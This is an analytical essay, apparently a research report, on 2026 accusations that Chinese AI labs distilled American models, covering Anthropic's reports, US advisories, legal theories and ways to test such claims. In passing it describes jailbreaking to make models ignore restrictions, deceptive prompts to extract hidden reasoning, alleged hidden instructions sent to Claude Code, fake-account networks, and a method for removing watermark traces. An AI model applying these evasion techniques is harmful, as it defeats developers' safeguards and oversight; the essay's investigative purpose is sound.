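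Anthropic published much more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that three Chinese laboratories had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the total. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude reason through varied tasks and grade answers, and also write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. MiniMax targeted Claude's coding and tool use abilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

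Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It said the labs got access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts and mix the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The White House took up the complaint in Kratsios's memo of 23 April, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking", or wording requests so that a model ignores its restrictions. He named no company. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. But he objected that they let foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can strip out safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

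The State Department soon accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may not have been independent confirmation.

In July Kratsios made his most specific charge, writing that "we have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" and that it had done so to develop its new Kimi K3 model (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). The same week, though, he said that "legitimate AI distillation" had a vital role in producing smaller and more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objects to distillation done secretly and without permission.

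The NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in advisory AA26-251A of 8 September. The table draws on The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024, used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4, for abilities including tool use, question answering and writing |
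| Moonshot | From mid-2025, used 18 American models, including Fable 5, for abilities including reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| Alibaba | In late 2025, used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted worked reasoning and data for reinforcement learning, and tried to slip hidden instructions to the coding tool Claude Code |
| StepFun | In late 2025 and early 2026, extracted reasoning and coding abilities |
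| Zhipu (Z.AI) | By mid-2026, extracted billions of fragments of text from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies also criticized the widely quoted figure of roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training one of its models, saying it left out the cost of data obtained by malicious distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies' correction is therefore fair for readers who thought $5.6 million was the full cost of a frontier model, but DeepSeek's figure could still be accurate for the final run.

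The "billions" of fragments are also few compared with the trillions used in pre-training, and at Fable's price a billion fragments of output cost only $50,000. If the extraction mattered, it was because of the quality of the answers rather than their number.

In the advisory, the agencies suggested that developers subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. As The Next Web pointed out, any customer the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

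Two days later, Anthropic published its largest figures in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). It accused seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The daily averages in the table are the number of exchanges divided by the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure | Average per day |
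|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |
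| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | | |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total, but the companies' totals are hard to compare because they cover very different periods. In the two weeks that Anthropic counted, DeepSeek sent requests at more than half Alibaba's average rate. Anthropic had told senators in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That period overlaps with the later one, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

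The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of copying, because an exchange can be one line or a long coding session. Anthropic said Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the replies as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way and kept at least some of the replies for training.

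If the relaying happened, the laboratories wronged their own customers as well as Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, one person who thought he was using Kimi was probably affiliated with the Chinese armed forces. He uploaded surveillance footage of one individual, from a system that included cameras outside military facilities in Chengdu, and the footage went to an American company. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests from engineers building a police system for tracking people. A government that had arranged these campaigns would presumably have kept its own surveillance data out of them. This counts against the idea that Beijing directed the distillation, though officials could still have known about it in general terms.

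It is also unclear how the September report fits with Kratsios's charge that Moonshot copied Fable. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's activity mentions Claude Opus, a different model, but not Fable. Kratsios may still be right, but Anthropic, the company best placed to confirm his accusation, did not do so in that account.

Anthropic says distillation is dangerous as well as unfair, because Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the student model. It says its own research found that a student gained dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. The claim is plausible, because a model that reasons better about software in general probably also gets better at attacking it. But the report gives no details of the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

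### Whether distillation is theft

Breach of contract is the easiest charge to support, but a developer's terms bind only the people who accepted them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic could sue the vendors for breach if they had accepted its terms, but it would be harder to sue a buyer who had not.

A successful contract suit normally brings only compensation for provable losses. Anthropic would have to show how many sales the copying cost it, and then collect the money from a company whose assets may all be in China. (Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so it has more to lose.)

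American courts have also limited what companies can enforce through their terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X, Elon Musk's social network, against Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects public web data. X didn't own its users' posts, and the judge held that X could not use its terms to create, in effect, a private copyright over them. A Chinese laboratory might make a similar argument about a model's answers. The argument would be weaker if the laboratory had lied to get an account, since Bright Data had mostly copied pages that anyone could see.

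A trade-secret suit would be most likely to succeed over the hidden reasoning. Anthropic withholds the raw text and tries to block requests designed to reveal it, which probably counts as reasonable protection. A court would still have to decide whether using deceptive prompts to extract the reasoning is reverse engineering or misrepresentation. The companies' location in China may be less of an obstacle. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the American trade-secret statute could apply to foreign sales by Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had used Motorola's stolen code, because some of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. Extracting secrets from servers in Virginia might also count as wrongdoing in the United States.

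Copyright gives American developers little protection against distillation. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright, and that writing a prompt is usually not enough to make somebody its author. Two months later a federal appeals court held that an author must be human. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights in an answer to the customer, so even if a court found a copyright, it might find that the customer owned it. It would be no easier to claim that the student model's weights infringe copyright, because they are different numbers from the teacher's and copyright doesn't protect methods or skills.

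Other countries take different views. British law recognises copyright in some computer-generated works, and in 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man who had used AI to generate a picture owned the copyright in it. The Chinese ruling would not help Anthropic much either, since it gave the rights to the user, not to the company that made the model.

The clearest crime in these accounts is fraud by resellers, which has little to do with distillation. Anthropic says that the resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use access credentials taken from legitimate businesses. Doing that is fraud regardless of how the customer uses the access. A laboratory that knew about it could share the guilt, but its knowledge is hard to prove when it buys from a reseller with many kinds of customers.

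"Theft" is therefore the right word for using stolen cards and credentials. It is arguable for copying the hidden reasoning, and under current American law it is misleading for ordinary answers that a customer paid for. Lawmakers seem to share some of these doubts about existing law. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would have officials assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The bill would also authorise sanctions, which don't require a court to find that theft occurred.

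### What Beijing and the companies reply

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The fullest reply came from the Commerce Ministry in July, after American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation titled *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

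A ministry can deny the accusations and also say that everybody distills without contradicting itself, but each claim slightly weakens the other. If the ministry were confident in its denial, it would not need to argue that distillation is normal.

Among other arguments, the ministry pointed out that Chinese models come out very soon after the American ones they supposedly copy, and implied that this left no time for copying. But distillation doesn't require starting a new model from scratch. A company can add another model's answers in the last weeks of post-training, and MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day. Still, the short interval suggests that Moonshot had done most of the work on Kimi K3 before it could use Fable.

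The ministry also said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and "have no legal backing". The first claim was too strong even in July, because Anthropic had already described how it linked accounts to particular laboratories, though it had not released the underlying records. The second is partly right, at least for ordinary answers, but distillation can still be unfair when it is lawful.

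The ministry supported the charge of a double standard by saying that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but it named none. Anysphere and Thinking Machines used Kimi models, but this is weak evidence of a double standard because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use. Beijing would need to identify an American company that had used false accounts to train on a closed Chinese model. The ministry added that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off Chinese open models. Their request shows that the models are useful, but the start-ups would want them regardless of how Moonshot and Alibaba had made them.

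In September Chinese officials mostly repeated their denials. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry objected to "groundless accusations and stigmatisation" (translated from the Chinese in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發*, 2026).

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Fox News for *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. Companies facing possible sanctions have legal reasons to say nothing, so their silence is weak evidence of guilt.

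DeepSeek has answered an earlier version of the charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had trained on web pages, which by then included plenty of text written by other companies' models. That is a reasonable answer about R1, but it doesn't cover DeepSeek's later models, and Anthropic's allegations mostly concern 2026.

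### Whether American laboratories did the same thing

The double-standard argument is much stronger when the comparison is with how American companies got their own training data. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic made its February accusation a few months after agreeing to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books could be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books.

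The discussion site Reddit has accused Anthropic of breaking the site's terms to get training data, which is closer to what Anthropic alleges against Alibaba. In a lawsuit filed in June 2025, Reddit claimed that Anthropic's software had collected users' posts, and that it had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped. Anthropic rejected the claims.

Defenders of the American companies say that distilling a rival's model is different from training on novels, because a distiller copies a rival to replace it. Qwen competes with Claude, but novelists don't. The difference is real, and it matters in American law. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to train a legal search tool on material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused to license the material to a competitor, so Ross got it through a middleman. In February 2025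 a federal judge, Stephanos Bibas, held that this was not fair use, partly because Ross meant to compete with Westlaw.

The Ross case resembles the distillation allegations more closely than any book case does. Ross could not buy from Thomson Reuters, so it got what it wanted through a third party and used it to build a substitute. The case would still only partly help Anthropic in court, because human editors wrote Westlaw's summaries and Thomson Reuters owned the copyright. The argument about competition can also be used against the American companies. Illustrators, translators and news publishers say that AI models trained on their work now take their customers. If copying is worse when it helps to replace the person copied, some of them have the same complaint as Anthropic and a stronger copyright claim.

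A second supposed difference is concealment. Laboratories that use false names know that the seller would refuse them. Web crawlers usually work more openly, but people who download books from a pirate library don't ask the writers' permission either. The distillers did pay someone for the answers, though some of the money went to fraudsters.

The best argument for the American side is that authors could sue Anthropic in its home courts and get paid, after a judge ruled partly in their favour, while Anthropic has no comparable way to make a Chinese laboratory pay. That will remain so as long as Chinese regulators treat the dispute as a matter of a foreign seller's private terms. But Anthropic had used the authors' books for years before it paid them, and many others whose work went into the same models have received nothing.

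Chinese developers have also used pirated books. In a 2024 paper on a model that reads images and text, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had taken more than a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. This makes it harder for Beijing to criticize American labs over their training data, since labs in both countries have used authors' work without permission.

Distillation may be wrong even if its critics are hypocritical, but anyone who condemns it needs a principle that they would also apply to companies in their own country. If developers may learn from anything they can lawfully obtain, ordinary distillation is acceptable, and the remaining wrongs are the false accounts and stolen cards, along with the pirated books. If developers need permission for all training data, most frontier models on both sides break the rule. A narrower principle would forbid copying someone's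 work to build a substitute for it. That would condemn much of what Anthropic alleges, but American companies would then owe something to the writers and artists whose customers they have taken.

Kratsios's distinction between permitted and covert distillation comes closest to this narrower principle, but he has applied it only to what people take from AI companies. Until someone in Washington also applies it to what AI companies take from others, Beijing's charge of a double standard is largely justified, even if every allegation about the false accounts is true.

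## How accusations of theft and copying are tested

Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Within days, researchers objected that nobody had produced any evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). One difficulty is that such an accusation combines five claims: that somebody collected a model's answers in bulk, that a particular company did it, that the company trained its own model on them, that the training made that model noticeably better, and that a government was behind the effort. Each claim needs separate evidence, which different people hold.

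| Claim | Best evidence | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody collected answers in bulk | Records of requests | The developer that supplied the answers | Heavy honest use looks similar |
| This company did it | Payment details, network addresses, staff identities | The developer, resellers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies | Resellers mix their customers' requests |
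| The answers went into training | Training files, or tests on the finished model | The accused company; outsiders can run some of the tests | Public web text leaves similar traces |
| They made a difference | Versions of the model trained with and without them | The accused company | The model might have improved anyway |
| The state was behind it | Orders, payments, messages | Intelligence agencies and the officials involved | Officials can know about an act without helping |

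Each claim needs its own proof. Prosecutors proved beyond a reasonable doubt that Linwei Ding took Google's files, but not that he took them to help the Chinese government.

The accused company holds the best evidence of how its model was trained and has little reason to share it. DeepSeek clarified R1's training data for *Nature*'s referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, but referees normally read a written description of the data and don't inspect the training files.

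### Accounts and payments

The American developers' best evidence comes from their own records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for, including accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that hit their usage limit almost at once, and groups of accounts that act in coordination. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also mention accounts with similar registration and payment details, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

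Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A company that leaves an AI agent working overnight also uses Claude around the clock, and a firm that compares models asks thousands of nearly identical questions. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can flag honest users and miss dishonest ones. The companies have not published error rates for their detectors. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 honest accounts would flag 10,000 out of ten million. Toner told the Senate that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

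Several signs together are much more convincing than one alone. If 100 accounts share a payment card, change their prompts at the same moment and all move to a new model on the day it comes out, they almost certainly don't belong to 100 unrelated people.

Linking such a group to a company is harder. According to TechRound, Anthropic said it used network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. Bouchard writes in *AI Distillation Explained* that, in Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. If Anthropic matched them correctly, this is strong evidence that people at Moonshot used Claude, but weaker evidence of what they used it for, because programmers everywhere use Claude to write software. The NSA, CISA and FBI themselves say that MiniMax used the coding tool Claude Code for internal software development. A Chinese company that does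 this breaks Anthropic's rules on who may be a customer, but it isn't necessarily training a model on Claude's answers.

Resellers can also hide a laboratory completely. A reseller can store its customers' conversations with Claude and sell the logs later. Anthropic's records would then show thousands of ordinary people asking genuine questions, with no trace of the laboratory that bought the logs. Some data vendors allegedly sold such logs to SenseTime, and Lawfare describes logs as a by-product of the Chinese AI market that powers distillation.

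Outsiders can rarely check these accusations. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security. But OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

### Similar answers

Researchers without access to a developer's records can compare what the models write, because language models have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a program to tell apart answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

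Their program identifies which model wrote a text, but an accuser wants to know which other model's output that model was trained on. Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that sells AI-detection software, tried to get closer to an answer in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained three classifiers to recognise text from four families of models and counted a result only when all three agreed. The false-positive rate was 0.04%. When they tested texts from DeepSeek's R1, the method labelled 74.2% of them as OpenAI's.

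The 0.04% is the rate at which the method mislabelled text from the four model families it was trained on. It does not measure how often the method would make an independently trained model look like a copy. Copyleaks also tested Microsoft's Phi-4. The classifiers failed to agree on 99.3% of its texts, and Copyleaks took this as a sign of independent training, but Microsoft's technical report describes OpenAI's GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher.

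*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025), by Hengxiang Zhang and colleagues, describes a more direct test of whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. Such a "student" model tends to assign unusually high probabilities to the words of its own answer when the question was in its training data, so the method measures the probability of each token in the answer. On one dataset, with the threshold set to flag 1% of the questions not used in training, the method caught 47% of those that were.

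That would be a poor way to judge a single prompt, but an accuser might have thousands. Suppose Anthropic tested Kimi K3 with 10,000 prompts from the suspicious accounts. If the method worked as well as it did in the paper, it would flag about 4,700 if Moonshot had trained on all of them and about 100 if Moonshot had trained on none. The prompts would have to be private, since Moonshot could have found public ones elsewhere. The paper's models were also much smaller than K3, so the error rates could be quite different.

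The test requires the student model's probabilities, which anyone can compute if the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot promised to publish K3's weights on 27 July, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Chinese companies that publish their models are thus easier to investigate than American companies that don't.

### Planted markers

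A developer can also mark its model's answers in advance. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described a scheme in 2023 in which a secret key sorts the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" word fragments before the model generates each one, and the model slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of these answers picks up a faint preference for green fragments.

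Anyone with the key can then count the green fragments in a model's output. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, n fragments from a model never exposed to the watermark should include about n/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 10,000 fragments, that means about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 is four standard deviations above the expected number, and a count at least that high would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests.

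In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues found that traces of watermarked text survive training. With access to a model's weights, they could detect these traces with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked.

A careful copyist can remove the traces, though. Leyi Pan and colleagues, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), did so by rewriting the answers before training, and also by cancelling out the student's preference for green as it wrote. The second method preserved what the student had learned. If a laboratory expected the test, finding no traces is therefore only weak evidence that it didn't copy.

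Mapmakers used to draw nonexistent streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. A developer could similarly invent a harmless detail, such as the name of a nonexistent software function, and show it only to one suspicious group of accounts. If a Chinese model later produced the same name, that would connect those accounts to that model, which neither account records nor a general watermark can do. However, some of the accounts may belong to honest customers, who would get false information.

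### When a model calls itself Claude

The most popular evidence against Kimi K3 was a screenshot in which it called itself "Claude", the name of Anthropic's assistant. According to The Insider, a later statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers.

A model trained on Claude's answers might well call itself Claude. Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?* cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who says distillation mostly transfers a model's style, which can include its name. But a model could also pick up the name from the public web, which now contains a lot of text in which Claude introduces itself. In December 2023, Google's Gemini identified itself as a chatbot made by Baidu when asked in Chinese, and hardly anyone concluded that Google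 had copied Baidu.

An example with made-up numbers can show the size of the update. Suppose there are 100 new models, 40 of which developers deliberately trained on Claude's answers. Of those 40, 60% sometimes call themselves Claude, and so do 20% of the other 60, because of web text in their training data.

- The models that call themselves Claude are then 24 distilled ones and 12 others. A model that does it has a 24 in 36 chance of being distilled, or 67%, up from 40%.
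- If Claude's answers are so common on the web that 40% of the other models do it too, the numbers are 24 and 24, and the chance is only 50%.
- With the original figures, 16 distilled models and 48 others never call themselves Claude. A model that passes the test still has a 16 in 64 chance of being distilled, or 25%.

When a model calls itself Claude, how strongly this suggests that it was distilled from Claude depends on how often models that weren't distilled from Claude do the same. Distillers could also easily suppress this sign, because they mostly send useful prompts, such as bugs to fix, and can delete every answer that contains the word "Claude".

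Asking K3 the same question 1,000 times would measure how often it gives the answer, but wouldn't reveal why. It would help more to compare K3 with a model released around the same time that nobody suspects of copying, and to look for details that web text is unlikely to supply. When DeepSeek's V3 called itself ChatGPT in December 2024, the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told TechCrunch (*Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, 2024) that accidental training on ChatGPT's output would not necessarily make a model reproduce OpenAI's customised messages. She said it would not be surprising if DeepSeek had partly distilled OpenAI's models. TechCrunch's reporter thought it more likely that a lot of ChatGPT text had simply got into the training data.

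Even a firm conclusion that K3 had learned from Claude would not show whether Moonshot opened the accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller or used a public dataset.

### The dates in the September advisory

Anyone can easily check an accusation of copying against release dates, since a developer can't train on a model that doesn't exist yet. The agencies allege that DeepSeek used 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

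| American model on the DeepSeek list | Release | In time for the original V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | No |

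The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not OpenAI product names. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025. So at most three of the 12 could have helped train the models that made DeepSeek famous.

A more charitable reading is that "V3" and "R1" include later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.1 that August, two weeks after GPT-5 (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). It released V3.2 in December 2025, late enough to have used every model on the list. But the agencies say this round of distillation ended in mid-2025. Three of the listed models came out after that, one of them at the end of September, so no reading makes the whole sentence true.

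The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's training cost figure. The $5.6 million was for the original V3, so the only listed models whose answers could have been left out of that cost are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini.

There are similar slips elsewhere. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the charge can only be about a later version of M2. Moonshot's list of 18 models includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", two names for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which nobody needs a false account to learn from, because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download and build on.

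Somebody may have copied the names from the settings of a system that sends requests to many models. This is a guess, but it would explain the duplicates and the odd names. It would also mean that the agencies have good evidence of which models the companies could reach, but much less of which answers the companies used in training. These errors don't affect Anthropic's own records, but they are a good reason to check the advisory's other details before accepting them.

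The charge about Fable and K3 is closer to plausible than its critics allow. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute says Fable only became publicly available on 1 July, and that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to Punto Informatico. The Insider dates K3's launch to 16 July, and Punto Informatico to 18 July. (Anthropic had published a safety report on Fable on 9 June, so some customers may have had access earlier.)

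Adding Fable's answers to a nearly finished K3 would have been a much smaller job. For example, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens (fragments of text) each would total 4 billion tokens. Working in parallel, 1,000 accounts, each receiving 100 tokens a second, would collect them in about 11 hours. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so training on all the answers once would take at most 6.7 × 10²² operations, using the rule of six operations per weight per token. That would take about two days on 1,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Choosing the prompts, filtering the answers and testing the result would take longer, but two weeks would be enough for a well-prepared team.

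So Moonshot could have used Fable, but K3 cannot owe most of its ability to a model that Moonshot could study for only about two weeks. Lambert adds that performance like Fable's requires reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to run through another company's API. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally by April or May. If so, the base model was finished before Fable came out.

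Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even if Fable's answers had improved K3 only slightly. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3 but is "nothing close to the whole story". He notes that a preliminary, unofficial estimate puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This suggests that Fable made little difference to K3's overall level, though earlier distillation may have helped set the trend.

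### What "likely" means

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, defines "likely" for American intelligence analysts as a chance of 55 to 80%. If the agencies used this definition when they wrote "likely with Chinese government awareness", they saw a 20 to 45% chance that the Chinese government was unaware. They may not have used it, since the directive binds the NSA and the FBI's intelligence staff but not CISA, which is outside the intelligence community.

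The directive also distinguishes the probability of a claim from confidence in it, which depends on the quality of the sources. An analyst might give a claim a 70% probability based on several intercepted messages, or based only on general knowledge of how China works. The advisory's summary doesn't give a confidence level, so readers can't tell which kind of evidence supports its claims.

The word "awareness" is also unclear about when officials knew. Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026 and American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July, so somebody in the Chinese government almost certainly knew of the allegations by September. It matters more whether officials knew of the campaigns when they allegedly began in late 2024, but the agencies' phrase could refer to either date.

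American agencies write differently about hacking. When CISA announced a joint advisory on break-ins at telecommunications companies in 2025, it called the hackers "PRC state-sponsored", without the qualifier "likely", and described a "deliberate and sustained campaign". The agencies also named three Chinese companies that they said supplied products and services to the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) uses the vaguer "China-linked".

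The agencies made a weaker claim about the state's role in distillation, and they hedged it. The Next Web noted that they were specific about the technique but cautious about the state's involvement. SecureWorld calls the claim of state awareness an inference and says the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The agencies may know more than they published, but the wording suggests they did not have a case for state backing that they were willing to make publicly.

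News reports can easily omit such hedges. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) kept the word "likely". CyberScoop left it out and wrote that political leaders in Beijing had "tacitly encouraged but not directed" the practice, which is a stronger claim than that they were aware of it.

### The accusers' interests and sources

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the companies they accuse. Latent Space observed that Anthropic's February report came while Dario Amodei was calling for stricter export controls, and shortly before the expected release of DeepSeek's V4. Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the September advisory came out weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Researchers at Fudan University argue that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite Congress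 and the executive branch behind one agenda.

These interests help explain when the accusations appeared, but they are weak evidence that the accusations are false. Anthropic repeated some of its claims in a letter to senators, and lying to Congress is a crime. Alibaba also has the money to sue for defamation. The accusers' interests probably have more influence on what they leave out. Anthropic has no commercial reason to say how many of the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba came from programmers getting help with ordinary work, or how many suspicious accounts turned out to be innocent. The accused companies have at least as strong an interest in denying everything or saying nothing.

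When several bodies make the same accusation, the number of original sources matters more than the number of accusers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. They also repeat Anthropic's February report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. On those points, the agencies' advisory adds official endorsement but apparently no new evidence.

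Other details seem to come from sources other than Anthropic. Anthropic cannot see what Chinese companies ask Gemini, GPT or Grok, so the parts of the advisory about those models must rest on other companies' records or on intelligence. According to NDTV, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between ways of reaching American models. Anthropic might infer such a system from traffic that jumps between routes, but a direct description would have to come from an informant, an intercept or a leaked file. The official case therefore probably goes beyond Anthropic's, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it is new.

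Accusations of copying will get harder to judge. The Insider reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on unauthorised copying in April. By pooling their records, they can catch a campaign that spreads its requests across all three. But if one company misidentifies a group of accounts, the others may now repeat the mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### The China Initiative

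The US Justice Department has already run one large campaign against Chinese theft of technology, and it went wrong often enough to be a warning. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and trade-secret theft. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and 148 defendants. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Of the defendants, 88% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

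The low conviction rate makes false accusations look more common than they were, because some defendants were hackers and officials in China whom American courts could not reach. The cases against academics are more troubling, and many were about grant forms. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding ties to China from the Department of Energy, then dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the department had not required him to disclose them. Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest. At his trial, an FBI agent admitted using false information to suggest that Hu was working for the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021.

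In these cases investigators suspected espionage, found none and charged the person with something easier to prove. The public heard about another China Initiative case and assumed that investigators had caught a spy. A distillation case could go wrong in the same way. An engineer in Hangzhou who uses Claude through a reseller has broken Anthropic's terms, but a careless accuser could easily describe him as part of a state-backed campaign of theft.

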